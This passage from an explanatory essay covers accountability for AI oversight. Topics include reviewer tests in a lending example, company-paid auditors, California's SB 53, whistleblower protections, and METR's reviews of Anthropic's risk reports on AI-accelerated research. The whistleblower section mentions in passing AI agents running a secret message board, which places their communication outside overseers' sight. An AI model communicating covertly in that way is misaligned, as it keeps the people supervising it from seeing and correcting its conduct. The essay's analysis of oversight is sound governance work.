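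A company can work out how much money a review saves or loses by comparing the reviewer's results with those of the system alone. In this example, the model approved 1,000 loans, 8% of them wrongly. As in the earlier example, a wrong approval costs 10,000, losing a good customer costs 2,000 and a review costs 50. Both reviewers below wrongly reject one good loan in ten.

| | Wrong approvals left | Good loans lost | Total cost, including reviews |
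|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 60% of errors | 32 | 92 | 554,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 20% of errors | 64 | 92 | 874,000 |

Compared with having no reviewer, the better reviewer saves the lender 246,000 and the weaker one costs it 74,000. Software should choose at random which cases go unreviewed, because a manager who wanted to make reviewers look good could give them only the easy cases. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the lender should run the comparison on past cases instead.

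Committees make too few decisions for these methods to work well. The lender could ask its oversight committee to predict the error rate of each model it approves, then compare the prediction with the actual rate six months later. Members might protect themselves by always predicting high error rates, but if developers and auditors also made predictions, the lender could see whether the committee's were consistently too high.

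### Auditors whom the company pays

All of these tests depend on someone inside the company wanting to know the answer. An outside auditor may be more willing to report bad news, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

A company may influence what its auditor examines. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes audits required by law, such as those of financial statements, from voluntary ones. In a voluntary audit, the auditor has to plan the purpose, scope and timing, and the parties have to agree on them. A lender could hire an excellent firm to check its data security, then tell customers that its model had passed an independent audit, even though nobody had tested the model for discrimination.

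The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

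The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Still, the result is a strong argument against letting a company choose its own auditor, which the White House accord with six AI companies allows. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan to create a standards body for AI safety without government oversight. If they do, they could influence both the standard and the choice of who checks compliance.

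### Regulators and courts

A regulator does not depend on the company it oversees for future work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, gives the state some information it could not previously demand. Certain developers must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, a report. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

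Late amendments weakened the bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, as a bill analysis for the California Legislature explains. They also removed public access to risk assessments of models that developers use internally. The emergency office receives summaries but must keep them confidential. The state can therefore question a company about a dangerous internal model, but outsiders cannot judge how well it does so.

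In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a federal bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on accountability would depend on what replaced them. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills, and Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

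Courts can force a company to hand over documents, which an auditor it has hired cannot do. But a lawsuit usually needs a victim who knows about the harm and can prove its cause. An applicant who is refused cannot see that the model misread thousands of other files. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

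### Staff who report problems

Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator or court does, but speaking up can be expensive. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to explain a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal.

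SB 53 partly closes this gap in California. Since January 2026, it has protected some employees of advanced AI developers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a catastrophic risk. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) puts the threshold for such a risk at 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) explains that the company may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from reporting such concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with authority to investigate.

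The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, so directors have information that does not depend on managers' presentations. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the law a step forward because it protects internal reports and requires companies to tell staff about their rights, but finds it inadequate.

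The law's main weakness is how few people it covers. The final text protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the changes left many workers with much less protection than the publicity suggested. For example, an engineer who came across AI agents' secret message board might not qualify if safety was not part of the job. The law also doesn't protect staff who report to the press, so someone who warned the public directly could not rely on it.

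Other places offer less specific protection. The EU's AI Act extends general EU whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so a lender's staff could report little under the Act. In August 2026, the US Congress was still considering whistleblower protection for AI workers. A statistician at an American lender would therefore have to rely on ordinary law, which may protect someone who reports illegal discrimination but probably not someone who warns that a lawful model is badly tested.

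Laws cannot remove all the risk of speaking up. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is very hard to prove, and that coworkers will draw their own conclusions either way.

### METR's review of Anthropic

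If a company lets outside reviewers see its internal evidence, they can find things that neither the public nor a regulator would notice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. One of these risks is that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for people to respond.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly explains the increase. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and did not take part in the review.

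In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, Benzinga, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

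METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The report's wording was accurate for the 1.97 figure, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

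Alongside this review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The stronger evidence that the August report was misleading is the wording of its private version, which Anthropic already had when it published the public one. METR's estimate alone does not prove this, because it describes a later date and measures how fast the models improve, not how much AI helps the researchers.

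METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR needs companies to invite it back, which gives it an incentive to please them, but it still published an unwelcome finding.

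Anthropic's control over what METR could publish varied between reviews. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR (2026)). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)) was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but did not redact anything. In November, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

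Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing the details could worsen the problem under review. But without the evidence, readers must trust METR's judgment without being able to check it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

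By Bovens's definition, METR did not fully hold Anthropic to account. METR could ask questions and pass judgment, but Anthropic could decline its requests, and METR could not impose consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Congress could then read the redacted evidence without making it public.

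On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It had told investors the week before that it might soon do this, so outsiders cannot tell how much METR's review contributed.

METR's earlier work suggests that reviews can improve a company's reasoning over time. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the conclusion had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and takes into account changes Anthropic planned. By August, the private report's figures were detailed enough for METR to check the company's wording against them.

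The reviews were slow, however. METR published its findings 12 weeks after the August report. If models were improving at twice the old rate, they progressed about as much in those 12 weeks as they used to in 24.

Reviewers can also miss problems that a company has not noticed itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, describes Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but a reviewer who relied on its records during those months could easily have believed that the safeguards were complete.

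### What the checking costs

People who expect blame for one kind of mistake tend to make the opposite one. Bail judges, for example, became stricter just before an election. Suppose fear of approving a bad loan makes the lender's better reviewer reject one good loan in five instead of one in ten. If the reviewer catches no more errors than before, the saving on 1,000 loans falls from 246,000 to 62,000. Records of bad lending would not include the extra 92 people who were refused loans.

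Reviewing changes before release can prevent harm, but it can also delay urgent repairs. If five bodies each take a week to approve a change, one after another, the repair of a faulty model has to wait five weeks, just as a new model does. The lender should let developers fix an urgent fault before review and have the fix reviewed within a few days, as long as the change makes the model safer or restores an approved version.

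Two reviewers can catch fewer errors than one. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they will catch 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 35%, together they will catch about 58%, slightly less than one careful reviewer. Giving them different jobs helps. For example, one could check the applicant's documents while the other checks the model's reasoning.

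When overseers rely on one another, it can be unclear who is responsible for a failure. An oversight committee can say that the auditors found nothing, while the auditors say that they relied on the committee's approval. Each body should therefore record what it checked and what it left to others.

### Which remedy fits which failure

The remedies solve different problems, so a company should find out what went wrong before adding another check. For example, planted errors will expose an underwriter who approves files without reading them, but they will not help an auditor who is afraid of losing a client.

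| Failure | Remedy most likely to help | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer does not read the files | Planted errors and spot checks | Reviewers learn to recognise the tests |
| A reviewer makes the system's results worse | Comparison with the system left alone | The lender ignores losses that fall on applicants |
| An overseer gains from a launch | Separate pay and appointment, and fixed terms | The overseer hopes for a job with the people under review |
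| An auditor softens the findings | Someone else assigns and pays the auditor | The auditor cannot see the important evidence |
| Managers hide bad news | Protected reporting, and internal auditors who report to the board | Nobody notices the problem |
| A public report leaves out important doubts | A reviewer who can read the private version | The public cannot check the reviewer's evidence |
| An applicant receives an unfair refusal | Appeals and courts | The applicant does not know that the refusal was unfair |

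Holding overseers to account does not remedy every failure. If developers, auditors and regulators all rely on the same faulty test, they can be honest and independent and still approve a dangerous model. More varied tests make this less likely, but people cannot design tests for dangers they have not thought of.

Accountability also cannot settle disagreements about values. A lender that refuses fewer good applicants will usually make more bad loans, and measuring its reviewers cannot establish the right balance. Accountability can at most require a particular person to explain the choice to people who can reject it.

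A safety committee can delay its own company's model, but only a government or an agreement between companies can make competitors wait. Lau and colleagues report that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down.

Most accountability comes after the event. An underwriter who expects to explain a bad loan next month has a reason to be careful today, and the lender can usually compensate the customer. But if an AI system could do irreparable damage, questioning the people responsible afterwards will not help the victims, so someone with the power to refuse permission has to question them before the system runs.
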